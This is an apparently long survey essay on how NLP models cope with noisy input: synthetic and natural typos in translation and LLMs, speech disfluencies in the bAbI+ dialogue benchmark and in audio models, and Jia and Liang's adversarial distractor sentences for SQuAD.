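Leaving deletion out of the mixture loses 8.38 of the 10.85 points gained, while leaving out swaps loses almost nothing. Substitution slightly hurts when used alone, but the mixture is 3.11 points worse without it. The right-hand column is the better guide because a single noise affected only 10% of words, compared with 40% for the full mixture, so the low scores in the left-hand column may partly reflect the smaller amount of noise. French and Czech followed the same pattern.

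Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that deletion and insertion matter because they change the distances between letters. Their system uses the same kind of letter filters as charCNN. For example, a filter six letters wide might respond to "fahren". If a typist hits the wrong key and produces "fajren", five letters still match the filter. If the "h" is missing, the letters after it shift one place, and at most three letters of "faren" can line up with the filter at once. An extra letter in the middle, as in "fahxren", has the same effect. Training only on substitutions and swaps does not expose a model to this shift, and none of Belinkov and Bisk's synthetic noises added or removed a letter.

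The two studies also differ in their models and in how they added noise. Karpukhin and colleagues used a transformer, a newer design than the recurrent network in charCNN. They damaged 40% of the words and drew new errors each epoch, whereas Belinkov and Bisk damaged every eligible word and made one fixed noisy copy. No experiment changed these factors one at a time.

In the ablation, the mixture without deletion kept the newer design, the clean words and the fresh errors, but it recovered only 11% of the German loss, close to the earlier study's 8%. The choice of errors therefore probably explains most of the gain on natural misspellings. The lighter dose of noise more likely explains the good scores on clean text, since Heigold and colleagues also kept half their sentences clean and their scores on clean text barely fell.

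Imitating human errors more closely can help further, at least in spelling correction. *Spelling Correction with Denoising Transformer* (2021) compares training on uniformly random typos with training on typos that follow patterns in people's search queries. Training on the realistic typos gave better results, including on misspellings from Wikipedia and other collections unrelated to search.

### Why Reddit posts are a different problem

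Karpukhin and colleagues also tested their noise-trained systems on Reddit posts, without adding errors to them. With noise training, the score fell from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French and rose from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English, so the training made no clear difference.

They attribute this to the Reddit posts, which contain relatively few misspellings. Translation systems struggle more with the posts' new words and names, borrowings from English, loose grammar and emoticons. Many of the unusual spellings are also deliberate and far from the standard form. For example, French users shorten "catholique" to "catho", which takes five deletions, while the training noise makes at most one change per word. Karpukhin and colleagues call the result preliminary because they tried few kinds of noise, but the explanation is convincing, since a system can't gain much from learning to handle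 errors that rarely occur.

Vaibhav, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise*, tried to imitate more of Reddit's distinctive features. Their French–English system, trained on parliamentary debates, scored 14.42 on Reddit posts. After they continued training it on 100,000 debate sentences with added spelling errors, swear words, stray function words and emoticons, its score fell to 13.53. This is possibly because they put the errors into both languages, so the system was also learning to write misspelled English.

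The noise did help prepare the system for real data. Further training on about 20,000 Reddit sentences with human translations raised the score to 25.05, compared with 23.74 when the system went straight from clean debates to Reddit. Part of that gain may come from the extra round of training, since training on clean TED talks instead of the noisy debates gave 24.10.

Their best method translated French debate sentences into English and back, using a tag to prompt the translation models for Reddit-style text. Training on the results brought the score to 20.49 before any direct training on Reddit posts, and to 25.75 afterwards. But the models that produced this text had been trained on the Reddit collection, so the method still needs real examples. It changes vocabulary and tone as well as spelling, which fits Karpukhin and colleagues' account of what makes the posts difficult.

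### Wrong translations do far more harm than misspelled input

Researchers also use "noise" to mean training pairs whose two sides don't match. Such pairs are common when software gathers translations from the web. Khayrallah and Koehn (2018), in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, inspected 200 German–English pairs from one such collection and accepted 23% of them. In 41%, the two sentences were not translations of each other.

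They then added artificial bad pairs to a clean training set and measured the effect on ordinary German text. The clean system scored 27.2 BLEU. The percentages give the amount of bad data relative to the clean data:

| Added pairs | 5% | 20% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| German on both sides | 17.6 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| English on both sides | 27.2 | 26.7 | 26.9 |
| Sentences paired at random | 26.5 | 26.3 | 25.3 |
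| German words in random order | 26.9 | 26.4 | 25.5 |

The damage depends on which side of the pair is wrong, as the first two rows show. When the German sentence is also used as its own English translation, the system learns to copy. With 20% of such pairs, 60% of its outputs were exact copies of the German input. When English appears on both sides, the system still learns to produce good English, and its performance barely changes. Random pairing also supplies wrong translations but does little damage, probably because it gives the network no simple, consistent rule to learn.

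Peters and Martins cite this study as a warning that training on noise can lower scores on clean text. The study supports that warning for bad translations but provides little evidence about typos. A misspelled German sentence with its correct English translation is still a valid training pair if a reader could make out the German. Karpukhin and colleagues' scores on clean text suggest that a moderate number of such pairs does almost no harm.

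### Typos and large language models

The robustness that Peters and Martins found in newer translation models extends to real errors. They translated English tweets into German, both as written and after people had corrected the spelling, and estimated the quality of each translation. Leaving the spelling uncorrected lowered the estimated quality by 6.54 points for the conventional OPUS system but by only 1.15 for GPT-3.5.

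Typos can still cause trouble in other tasks. Zhao and colleagues built MulTypo, which imitates human typos in 12 languages. It puts typos more often in longer words and towards the middle or end of a word. It replaces letters with their neighbours on the local keyboard, and swaps two letters only if a touch typist would type them with different hands. It never alters numbers. On average, English speakers judged 10.0 out of 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with 4.8 for sentences with unrestricted letter changes.

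One study tested 18 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, putting typos into 10%, 40% or 70% of the words but leaving the task instructions clean. Accuracy generally fell as the typos increased. The Qwen models' scores hardly changed at the 10% rate on natural language inference, a task in which a model classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. On school mathematics problems, Qwen's accuracy fell from about 40% on clean text to about 27% at the 70% rate.

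Zhao and colleagues conclude that typos harm reasoning more than classification because they disrupt multi-step solutions. Errors can accumulate across steps. If typos gave each step an extra 3% chance of going wrong, a ten-step solution would fail about 26% of the time, while a single-step judgment would fail 3% of the time. A classifier can also often reach the right answer from the words that remain legible, but a mathematics problem may depend on a single garbled phrase, such as "twice as many". MulTypo doesn't alter numbers, so changed figures can't explain its effect.

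A comparison of three sources of typos complicates this picture. It used the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on English, German, French and Hindi, and gave these accuracies in per cent:

| Source of typos | Inference, 10% of words | Inference, 70% | Mathematics, 10% | Mathematics, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MulTypo | 55.83 | 43.20 | 53.80 | 38.80 |
| Unrestricted letter changes | 56.25 | 40.67 | 46.90 | 12.00 |
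| Wikipedia edits | 57.65 | 38.80 | 53.30 | 16.40 |

The mathematics scores fall further in every row, but the inference scores have much less room to fall because the task has only three possible answers and guessing earns about 33%. With MulTypo, the inference score loses 56% of its margin over guessing, while the mathematics score loses 28% of its value. With Wikipedia edits, the losses are 78% and 69%. Mathematics loses more only with unrestricted changes. The evidence that reasoning is more fragile is therefore stronger for light typos than for heavily damaged text.

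A good score on simulated typing errors, even realistic-looking ones, may overstate how well a model handles everything people write. At the 70% rate in the table, the model solved more than twice as many mathematics problems with MulTypo errors as with errors from Wikipedia, though the meaning-changing edits in the Wikipedia list probably account for part of the gap.

Larger models were usually more robust. A 10% typo rate lowered the average score of the smallest Gemma model by 9.9% and that of the largest by 3.7%, but the smallest and largest Qwen models both dropped by 5.7%. Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, raised scores on text without typos but didn't make the models more robust. Adding more worked examples to the prompt didn't make them more robust either.

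A typing error can do more damage in Japanese because people usually type the sound of a word in Roman letters, which software then converts into Japanese characters. To write "participation", someone types "sanka". If they swap the last two letters, the software may turn "sanak" into two unrelated characters and a stray "k".

Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, simulated such mistakes in 384 multiple-choice questions. They altered 10% of the eligible characters or words, left the answer choices clean, and tested 11 models with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters. The average accuracies were:

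| Error | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.9% |
| Two typed letters exchanged | 56.2% |
| One typed letter replaced | 54.2% |
| Wrong word with the same sound | 60.5% |
| English word typed in Japanese mode | 60.9% |
| Wide forms of letters and digits | 61.0% |

Only the first two kinds of error lowered accuracy by more than a fraction of a point. Exchanged letters lowered it by 10.9 points on everyday common-sense questions but by 2.5 on a broad test of academic knowledge. Mibayashi and Ohshima didn't measure how well people answer the damaged questions, so some of those questions may no longer be valid.

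The result for words that sound the same is more surprising. In one question, "currently" was replaced with "original sin", which has the same pronunciation in Japanese, and the model still answered correctly, probably because the rest of the question made the meaning clear. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) partly explains how models make such repairs. It identifies neurons involved in correcting typos and finds that those in the early and late layers rely on nearby text, while those in the middle layers use the wider context. The loss may also be small because the Japanese test made substitutions only for a fixed list of words and replaced only 10% of their occurrences.

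### Noise training for large models

Researchers have recently tried noise training on large models too, with mixed results. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on clean text and on text with random character replacements. The tasks were to identify the topic of a news story and to judge whether a film review was positive. They then tested the models with the same kind of noise, replacing each character with a probability of 10% or 30%. Accuracies are in per cent:

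| Model and task | Training | Clean | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, news | Clean | 67 | 67 | 46 |
| | Noisy | 68 | 69 | 59 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, reviews | Clean | 90 | 79 | 57 |
| | Noisy | 87 | 77 | 62 |
| 7 billion parameters, news | Clean | 76 | 76 | 61 |
| | Noisy | 72 | 73 | 66 |
| 7 billion parameters, reviews | Clean | 91 | 83 | 55 |
| | Noisy | 91 | 88 | 74 |

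Tao and colleagues emphasise gains of 13 and 19 points from noisy training at the highest noise level, where about 83% of five-letter words contain at least one wrong character. At the 10% level, noisy training helps in two cases and hurts in two. Clean accuracy holds steady in two of the four comparisons and falls by 3 or 4 points in the other two, though the paper describes it as essentially unchanged. Because training and testing used the same noise, these results don't show whether the gains carry over to human errors.

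Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, added noise to the instructions used for instruction tuning. They used six perturbations, including misspellings, deleted words and shuffled words, and found mostly small gains. The clearest gain was for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. With every test instruction perturbed, the model scored 50.6 after tuning on clean instructions and 54.8 after tuning on a half-perturbed set. But it had scored 54.9 before any instruction tuning, so the noise prevented a loss without improving on the original model. The results are also averaged over the six perturbations, so they don't show how much the misspellings contributed.

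### Letters and bytes as input

Another option is to change the units of text that a model takes in. Most language models still use subwords. Tao and colleagues found that replacing one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 subwords on average, while deleting a whole word changed 1.0 to 1.7. They then trained four models in the same way to judge how similar two sentences are. With 10% of characters replaced, the character-level model kept 70% of its clean score, compared with 49% to 55% for the three subword models.

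Other recent comparisons have found similar results. *TokSuite* (2025) reports that models whose vocabularies keep more words whole tend to be more vulnerable to typos, because one wrong letter breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) compares models that read text as bytes, the units in which computers store characters, with a Llama 3.2 model that uses subwords. The byte models were considerably more accurate on text with character noise, but also more accurate on clean text.

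However, splitting words into unfamiliar pieces can't be the whole problem. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that when correctly written Chinese text was split into single characters, a Qwen model's accuracy fell only from 77.8% to 74.2% on a knowledge test and from 78.8% to 76.8% on mathematics. A Chinese character carries more meaning than a letter, so the result may not apply fully to English, but it suggests that wrong or missing letters do harm beyond changing how the text is split. Byte and character models are also much slower than subword models, as Peters and Martins note, because they have to process much longer sequences.

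## Adding hesitations and self-corrections to dialogue

Speech contains noise such as hesitations and self-corrections, which linguists call disfluencies. For example, someone who asks for "french, no sorry, spanish food" names two cuisines but wants only the second. In 2017, Shalyminov and colleagues tested whether a dialogue system trained on clean text could handle disfluencies.

### Booking a restaurant

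They started from bAbI, a set of artificial conversations by Facebook AI Research in which a user books a restaurant table. The system asks about cuisine, location, price range and number of people. It then issues a database command, or API call, such as "api_call french london four expensive". The training and test sets each contain 1,000 dialogues.

Accuracy on the final API call measures understanding better than accuracy on the other replies, because a model can get most replies right by learning the order of the questions. For example, the system asks how many people are coming regardless of whether they want French or Spanish food. In *Analysing the potential of seq-to-seq models for incremental interpretation*, Hupkes, Bouwmeester and Fernández (2018) count only seven different replies in the data, compared with 300 possible API calls. A call is correct only if all four details are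 correct, and no call in the test set appears in the training set.

The two measures can diverge widely. In a companion paper, *Bootstrapping incremental dialogue systems from minimal data*, Eshghi, Shalyminov and Lemon (2017) trained a neural model on five dialogues. The model predicted 72.6% of the system's replies but almost none of the API calls.

To make the perturbed version, bAbI+, Shalyminov and colleagues inserted disfluencies into the user's turns from fixed templates:

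| Disfluency | Share of user turns | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitation | 40% | we will be eight | we will be uhm eight |
| Correction | 21% | with spanish food | with french food uhm sorry with spanish food |
| Restart | 5% | good morning | good morning uhm yeah good morning |

One turn can contain up to three disfluencies. They never change the correct API call, whereas some of Niu and Bansal's dialogue perturbations change what the system should say. A person would have no trouble understanding any of the examples, so the perturbed inputs look valid.

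### How a memory network picks a reply

The model under test was a memory network, which had scored 100% on the clean task. It doesn't compose its replies but picks them from a list of candidates, in four steps:

1. It turns each earlier utterance into a single vector mᵢ by adding up the embeddings of its words, with weights that depend on each word's position. The user's latest utterance becomes a vector u in the same way.
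2. It compares u with every stored utterance and converts the results into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1:

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(u^{\top}m_i)}{\sum_j \exp(u^{\top}m_j)}$$

3. It combines the stored utterances according to those weights, with cᵢ as the output vector for utterance i:

$$o=\sum_i p_i c_i$$

4. It represents each candidate reply y as a vector W(y) and picks the candidate with the highest value of (o + u)ᵀW(y).

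The first step makes "french, no sorry, spanish" hard to handle because it puts both cuisines into one vector, which raises the score of French and Spanish API calls alike. The attention weights apply to whole utterances, so they can't favour one word over another within the same utterance.

The phrase "no sorry" is little help either, because in a weighted sum, "sorry" at a given position adds the same amount to a candidate's score whether "french" came before or after it. The main remaining clue is word position, since the model could learn to give later words more weight. Hesitations and restarts make that clue less reliable by pushing words later. Clean training dialogues don't teach the model to favor later words, because each detail in them has only one value.

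### What more training data achieved

The memory network trained on clean dialogues got 28% of the API calls right on bAbI+. Shalyminov and colleagues then trained it on perturbed dialogues, and made larger training sets by inserting new random disfluencies into the same original conversations:

| Training dialogues | Accuracy on training set | Accuracy on bAbI+ test | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
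| 1,000 clean | 100% | 28% | – |
| 1,000 perturbed | 72% | 53% | 35% |
| 5,000 perturbed | 72.7% | 60.7% | 45% |
| 50,000 perturbed | 82.6% | 78.2% | 70% |
| 100,000 perturbed | 83.3% | 80.5% | 73% |

The perturbations lowered the original model's score by 72 points. Training on 1,000 perturbed dialogues recovered 25 of those points, or 35%, and training on 100,000 recovered 52.5, or 73%. The score on clean text barely fell; after training on 1,000 perturbed dialogues, the model still got 99% of the calls right.

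Corrections can explain most of the original failure. A dialogue has about five user turns. If each turn had an independent 21% chance of containing a correction, about 31% of dialogues would contain none (0.79 to the fifth power). A model that handled hesitations and restarts but failed on every correction would score about 31%, close to the actual 28%.

Shalyminov and colleagues concluded that a memory network can learn to process disfluencies but needs an impractical amount of data. However, the training accuracies suggest that the model's design limited it more than the amount of data did. When trained on 1,000 perturbed dialogues, the model got only 72% of the calls right on those same dialogues. With 100,000, it did almost as well on the test set as on the training set, so more dialogues of the same kind could hardly have helped.

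Hupkes and colleagues confirmed this a year later with a different network, which processes the dialogue word by word, applies attention to individual words, and writes the API call one word at a time. After training on clean dialogues, it scored 100% on clean text and 50.4% on bAbI+. Training on 1,000 perturbed dialogues raised its bAbI+ score to 98.7%. A version without attention got almost no calls right, even on clean text.

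They also found that the model trained on clean text was nearly perfect on dialogues that contained only hesitations and restarts. When the user made a correction, the model seemed to pick at random between the original value and the corrected one.

The network could have reached 98.7% without understanding corrections, by always using the last value mentioned, which in bAbI+ is always the right one. Hupkes and colleagues found little evidence that the network tracks the structure of corrections. They trained a simple classifier to tell from the network's internal state whether a word belonged to the repair, such as "spanish" in the example above. When it flagged a word in a self-correction, it was right only 21% of the time.

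Another possible shortcut is for a model to rely on phrases such as "no sorry", which appear in every correction in bAbI+. In Switchboard, a collection of American telephone conversations, only 18.5% of self-corrections contain such a phrase. When Hupkes and colleagues removed these phrases from the test dialogues, accuracy fell only from 100% to 97%. However, these figures seem to cover all the system's replies, and only about one reply in seven is an API call. If all the new errors were in API calls, accuracy on those calls would have dropped by about 20 points.

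### The case for a grammar

Shalyminov and colleagues offered DyLan as an alternative. DyLan is a parser, a program that uses a grammar to work out what a sentence means. It updates a record of the meaning after each word and keeps the earlier versions. In "with italian yeah sorry with spanish cuisine", it goes back to the version from before "with italian" and continues from there with the new words.

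Without any training on disfluent dialogues, DyLan extracted all the right details and no wrong ones from every dialogue in both bAbI and bAbI+. Shalyminov and colleagues argue from this result that linguistic knowledge generalises to cases where learning from examples fails.

A reviewer objected that the result was trivial for a carefully tuned rule-based system. The researchers replied that they had added no special rules, because the grammar already covers self-corrections in any subject. That answers the objection about tuning the parser to bAbI+, but the comparison still favours the parser. One of the researchers extended the grammar by hand to cover the words and constructions in bAbI, while the memory network had only examples to learn from. The same team also chose the disfluencies, all of types that the grammar's designers had in mind. A perfect score on a fixed set of templates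 shows that the parser works as intended, but it is weak evidence of how the parser would handle real speech, in which people also break off mid-word and correct themselves without saying "sorry".

The companion study gives a more mixed picture of the grammar's advantage. Eshghi and colleagues used DyLan to build a complete dialogue system from between one and five clean dialogues. They measured how many of the system's replies it predicted correctly:

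| Training dialogues | Grammar, clean | Memory network, clean | Grammar, bAbI+ | Memory network, bAbI+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.1% | 2.8% | 59.4% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 73.4% | 59.2% | 65.3% | 56.8% |
| 5 | 74.1% | 72.6% | 65.2% | 73.2% |

The grammar is far ahead after one dialogue, but after five the memory network has nearly caught up on clean text and has overtaken the grammar on bAbI+. Eshghi and colleagues point out that these replies are easy to predict and that the memory network still fails on the API calls. The 74% and 65% they emphasise for their own system come from the same easy measure, so the same caution applies.

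Shalyminov (2020) later took a more balanced view in *Data-Efficient Methods for Dialogue Systems*. He still considered a grammar efficient with only a handful of examples, but acknowledged that grammars with wide coverage of natural speech are notoriously hard to write. He used neural models for the rest of that work. One of them, DiKTNet, first learns general patterns from conversations on dozens of subjects and then adapts to a new subject with a few example dialogues.

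### Detecting disfluencies in real speech

Another way to handle disfluencies is to find them first and pass a cleaned-up sentence to the dialogue system. *Multi-Task Learning for Domain-General Spoken Disfluency Detection in Dialogue Systems* (Shalyminov, Eshghi and Lemon, 2018) trains a network on about 90,000 utterances from Switchboard with hand-marked disfluencies. The network labels each word as it arrives and, during training, also learns to predict the next word. The paper tests it on bAbI+ without further training.

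It transferred well to hesitations, with an F1 score of 0.91 for spotting the inserted words. It also transferred well to short restarts such as "in a um in a", scoring 0.997 for the whole repair, but the score fell to 0.66 on restarts that went back to the beginning of the sentence. On corrections such as "Italian, sorry, Spanish", both it and the earlier detector used for comparison had zero accuracy.

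The likely reason is that real speakers mostly repeat themselves. The most common repairs in Switchboard are strings like "i i i" and "it was it was", and repairs introduced by "sorry" make up about 0.009% of the total. Shalyminov and colleagues could not rule out that corrections are inherently harder, but Hupkes and colleagues' results suggest that a network can learn them from enough examples.

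Belinkov and Bisk found that training on synthetic typos did little for natural ones. Here, training on natural disfluencies didn't prepare a model for synthetic ones. This result also casts some doubt on how realistic bAbI+ is. In 2017, its makers called a 21% rate of corrections conservative, citing counts of self-corrections in 20% of turns in everyday British conversation and 40% in conversations about a shared task. If those counts include simple repetitions, bAbI+ contains many more changes of mind than ordinary talk does.

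### Tests on language models since 2025

Large language models have seen far more text than these networks, including many apologies and changes of mind, but small ones still lose accuracy on disfluent transcripts. In *Mind the Pause*, Kumar, Gain and Ekbal (2026) gave two models with 3 billion parameters fluent and disfluent versions of sentences in Hindi, Marathi and Bengali. Disfluencies lowered translation quality by 2.0 to 4.7 BLEU points. Experts also rated the models' answers to questions on a scale from 1 to 5, and Qwen's average in Hindi fell from 2.80 to 2.14. But none of the averages for fluent text exceeded 2.80, so the models struggled with these languages even without disfluencies.

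Template-made corrections are still used. *SpokenUS* (2026) describes prompting a language model to put a wrong value and then the right one into booking requests, as in "Tuesday- no, Wednesday". One of its patterns, "7pm... 8pm", has no apology, which makes it harder than anything in bAbI+.

*VocalBench-DF* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) used synthetic speech to test 22 models that take in audio directly. To test corrections, a voice asked one question, such as the capital of Italy, then said "No, wait, I mean" and asked for the capital of France instead. Models with up to 3 billion parameters kept on average 52% of their normal accuracy, while those above 8 billion kept 89%. Filler words reduced accuracy less, and even the smallest models kept 85%. The best result on corrections was 99%, reached both by Kimi-Audio, one of the audio models, and by a system in which Whisper transcribed the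 speech and GPT-4o answered the transcribed question.

The closest modern counterpart to bAbI+ uses real recordings. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, recorded 12 people making 100 requests that require API calls, such as booking a flight to New York and then changing it to Boston. A system passes only if it makes exactly the right calls with the right details:

| System | Requests with filler words | Requests with self-corrections |
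|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 62% | 59% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 62% | 47% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 59% | 35% |
| Ultravox | 41% | 35% |
| Grok | 48% | 29% |
| Whisper with GPT-4o | 45% | 18% |

Lin and colleagues describe self-correction as the hardest challenge, but GPT-Realtime scored only slightly lower on self-corrections than on filler words, and even lower on requests with pauses (56%). Only 21 scenarios had self-corrections, so one or two results can change a score noticeably. The test also has no fluent versions of the same requests, so it can't separate the effect of a correction from the difficulty of the task.

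Whisper with GPT-4o came last on these corrections, although the same combination had almost no trouble with Liu and colleagues' questions. In their test, the speaker repeated the whole question after the correction, so a system could ignore everything before the repetition. When a traveller says "make that Boston", the system has to change one detail and keep the rest of the request. Real recordings and requests that need several API calls probably add to the difficulty.

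Scores are lower still in Gosai, Vuong and colleagues' *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), where leading models passed an average of 18% of unscripted conversations in which speakers revised what they had said. But each conversation entered the test only after a contributor had kept talking to a model until it failed. The figure shows that models share many of these failures, but it doesn't measure how often corrections cause problems in ordinary use.

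In *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation*, Züfle, Teleki and colleagues (2026) had people translate 80 disfluent Switchboard utterances into eight languages and compared the results with machine translations. Here too, false starts and self-repairs caused most of the loss in quality, while filler words caused little.

Züfle and colleagues also question whether a system should remove disfluencies. Their raters perceived more intense fear and sadness in transcripts without disfluencies than in the originals, but another analysis of the same ratings found a smaller share of negative emotions in the cleaned transcripts (34%, against 39%). Still, whether to remove disfluencies depends on the task. An "uhm" before "eight" doesn't change the size of a restaurant booking, but in a translated conversation it may signal to the listener that the speaker is unsure.

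## Adding distracting sentences to reading tests

Jia and Liang added distracting sentences containing wrong answers to a reading test. Nothing in the text marked these answers as wrong, whereas a customer who asks for "french, no sorry, spanish food" signals that "french" was a mistake.

### The reading test

In *SQuAD*, crowd workers wrote 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. For each question, they highlighted the shortest piece of the paragraph that answered it, known as a span. For example, one question about a paragraph on the weather is what makes precipitation fall, and the answer is "gravity". Workers were asked to use their own words, and the website disabled copying and pasting, so that the questions wouldn't simply repeat the paragraph.

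A model answers by choosing a span of consecutive words from the paragraph. A 120-word paragraph contains 7,260 spans (120 × 121 / 2), but most are easy to rule out. If the question starts with "when", the answer is probably a date, and the paragraph may have only one or two. Finding the right sentence is fairly easy too. The simple statistical model published with the test picked the correct sentence 79.3% of the time, relying largely on shared words and grammatical patterns. By 2017 the best system had an F1 score of 84.7, compared with 91.2 for people.

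A model can therefore score well by looking for a span of the right type near words from the question. In most paragraphs only one span fits that description, so the test doesn't show whether the model used the rest of the question. A distractor adds a second span that almost fits.

### Four ways to build a distractor

Jia and Liang add text to the end of the paragraph and leave the question and answer unchanged. The new test item is valid as long as the added text doesn't contradict the answer. They put the text at the end because readers expect the first sentence of a paragraph to introduce its topic, and a sentence inserted in the middle could separate a pronoun from the name it refers to.

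Their main method, AddSent, has four steps. Take the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. A program changes the question so that it asks about something else. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a database of word meanings. It replaces names and numbers with a nearby word of the same part of speech in GloVe, a set of word embeddings. Here "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". If the program finds nothing to change, it returns the original item.
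2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types, such as person or date, and chose one fake answer for each. The real answer in this case is a proper noun that the software couldn't classify further, and the fake answer for that type is "Central Park".
3. About 50 hand-written grammar rules combine the changed question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
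4. Five crowd workers independently correct the sentence, which gives up to five versions. Three more workers throw out any that are ungrammatical or that conflict with the real answer. The program then runs the model on each remaining version and keeps the one that leads to the worst answer.

AddOneSent skips the final selection and adds one of the approved sentences at random. It needs no access to the model, while AddSent needs the model's answers to a few inputs.

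AddAny abandons grammar. It starts with ten random common words and improves them one position at a time. At each position it tries 20 random common words and every word of the question, and keeps the word that gives the lowest value of

$$\sum_{\hat a} P(\hat a \mid p+s,\,q)\;\mathrm{F1}(\hat a, a)$$

P is the probability that the model assigns to a possible answer â, so the sum is the F1 score the model would get on average if it drew its answer at random from those probabilities. The search uses this finer measure because most single words don't change the model's top answer. If a new word lowers the probability of "Prague" from 90% to 70%, the model still answers "Prague" and its actual F1 score stays at 1, but the expected score drops, so the program can detect that the word helped.

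AddAny needs far more access to the model than AddSent. It requires the model's output probabilities, and for an 11-word question, one pass over the ten word positions takes about 310 model runs. The search makes up to six passes, with extra starting strings after the third, so a difficult question can take thousands of runs.

AddCommon runs the same search but excludes the question's words from the candidates. Jia and Liang used it to test whether they could distract a model without such an obvious cue. None of the four methods uses gradients, so all of them are black-box.

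### How far the scores fell

Jia and Liang developed the methods on two neural models, Match-LSTM and BiDAF. They used each as a single network and as an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several networks. The scores are F1 on 1,000 questions:

| Added text | Access to the model | Match-LSTM, single | Match-LSTM, ensemble | BiDAF, single | BiDAF, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71.4 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 80.0 |
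| AddOneSent | None | 39.0 | 41.8 | 45.7 | 46.9 |
| AddSent | A few answers | 27.3 | 29.4 | 34.3 | 34.2 |
| AddCommon | Probabilities, many runs | 38.9 | 51.0 | 41.7 | 52.6 |
| AddAny | Probabilities, many runs | 7.6 | 11.7 | 4.8 | 2.7 |

AddAny reduced the four systems' average F1 score to 6.7. Jia and Liang then ran AddSent on 12 other published models that they had not used to develop it. Across all 16 models, the average F1 score fell from 75.4 to 36.4.

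Selecting the worst sentence accounts for only 10.2 points of that 39.0-point drop. AddOneSent, which adds a randomly chosen sentence and never runs the model, lowers the sixteen models' average score by the other 28.8 points, to 46.6.

A model's score on clean paragraphs was a poor predictor of its score on AddSent. The BiDAF ensemble scored 80.0 on clean paragraphs and 34.2 on AddSent, while Dynamic Chunk Reader scored lower on clean paragraphs (69.3) but higher on AddSent (37.8). The two versions of Mnemonic Reader did best on AddSent, at 46.2 and 46.6. Jia and Liang suggest that this model is better at gathering all the evidence for the correct answer because it compares distant parts of the paragraph.

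Their diagnosis of over-stability fits AddSent well but AddCommon less well. AddCommon's ten common words, chosen without regard to the question, have little resemblance to any answer sentence, yet they still lowered the average to 46.1. A model that changes its answer because of meaningless filler looks over-sensitive. The models probably had both weaknesses, and AddAny could exploit both because it can combine question words with whatever filler works.

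### Whether people are distracted too

These scores are evidence of a weakness in the models only if people can still answer the questions. Jia and Liang showed each item to three crowd workers and took the majority answer. People scored 92.6 on the original paragraphs, 89.2 on AddOneSent and 79.5 on AddSent.

Human scores fell by 13.1 points on AddSent, but this overstates how much the distractors fooled people. Most of the drop comes from counting only the worst result among up to five versions of each question, which different people answered.

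Ordinary mistakes could produce the drop with only two versions. If the F1 score of 89.2 is treated as an 89.2% chance of a right answer, the chance that two independent answers are both right is 79.6% (0.892 squared), almost exactly the AddSent figure. Five versions would lower it further if the errors were fully independent, but they aren't, because a confusing question confuses every group.

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, takes the argument to its extreme. Even a careful person disagrees with the majority on some items, and would score 0% on a test made only of those items.

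People's errors also look like ordinary slips. When people answered a question correctly on the original paragraph but incorrectly on AddSent, they chose words from the added sentence in only 27.3% of cases, compared with 96.6% for the four main models. AddOneSent gives a fairer comparison because it involves no selection. On that test, people lost 3.4 points and the sixteen models lost 28.8.

Jia and Liang also read 100 of the added sentences that had fooled the BiDAF ensemble. They found only one that a reader could take as an answer to the question, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". They also found seven minor grammar errors, such as "Alaskan Archipelago are made up almost entirely of hamsters". They found no contradictions in 100 AddAny strings, but didn't test these on people because the search would have required asking people thousands of questions.

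### Which questions survived

The models often still answered correctly after AddSent added a distracting sentence if the question repeated a phrase from the original paragraph. Of the questions that the BiDAF ensemble continued to answer correctly, 41.5% shared four consecutive words with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it got wrong after the addition. An exact match presumably made the model more likely to choose the real answer sentence over the added one.

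The ensemble was also fooled less often when the question was short. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of its successes and 11.8% of its failures. AddSent changes at least one word of every question. In a long question, most of the words stay the same, so the new sentence still looks relevant, but in a short question the change may remove the only word that would have made the sentence look relevant.

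A model may also give some words in a question more weight than others. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) measured this for QANet, a newer SQuAD model. They used integrated gradients, which gradually moves the embeddings of an empty question towards those of the real one, adding up each word's contribution to the probability of the model's answer.

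They applied it to 1,000 AddSent items whose original versions QANet had answered correctly. The added sentences fooled QANet on 508 of them. Sentences that contained a heavily weighted noun or adjective succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 37% for those that didn't.

On a question about whom Kubiak replaced after "Super Bowl XXIV", QANet gave little weight to "Super", and adding a sentence about "Champ Bowl XXV" made it answer wrongly. On a question about Victoria's rank in Australia by gross state product, QANet gave a lot of weight to "Australia", and adding a sentence about Adelaide's rank in New Zealand did not mislead it. When Mudrakarta and colleagues put "Australia" back into the added sentence, QANet answered wrongly, even though the sentence was still about Adelaide.

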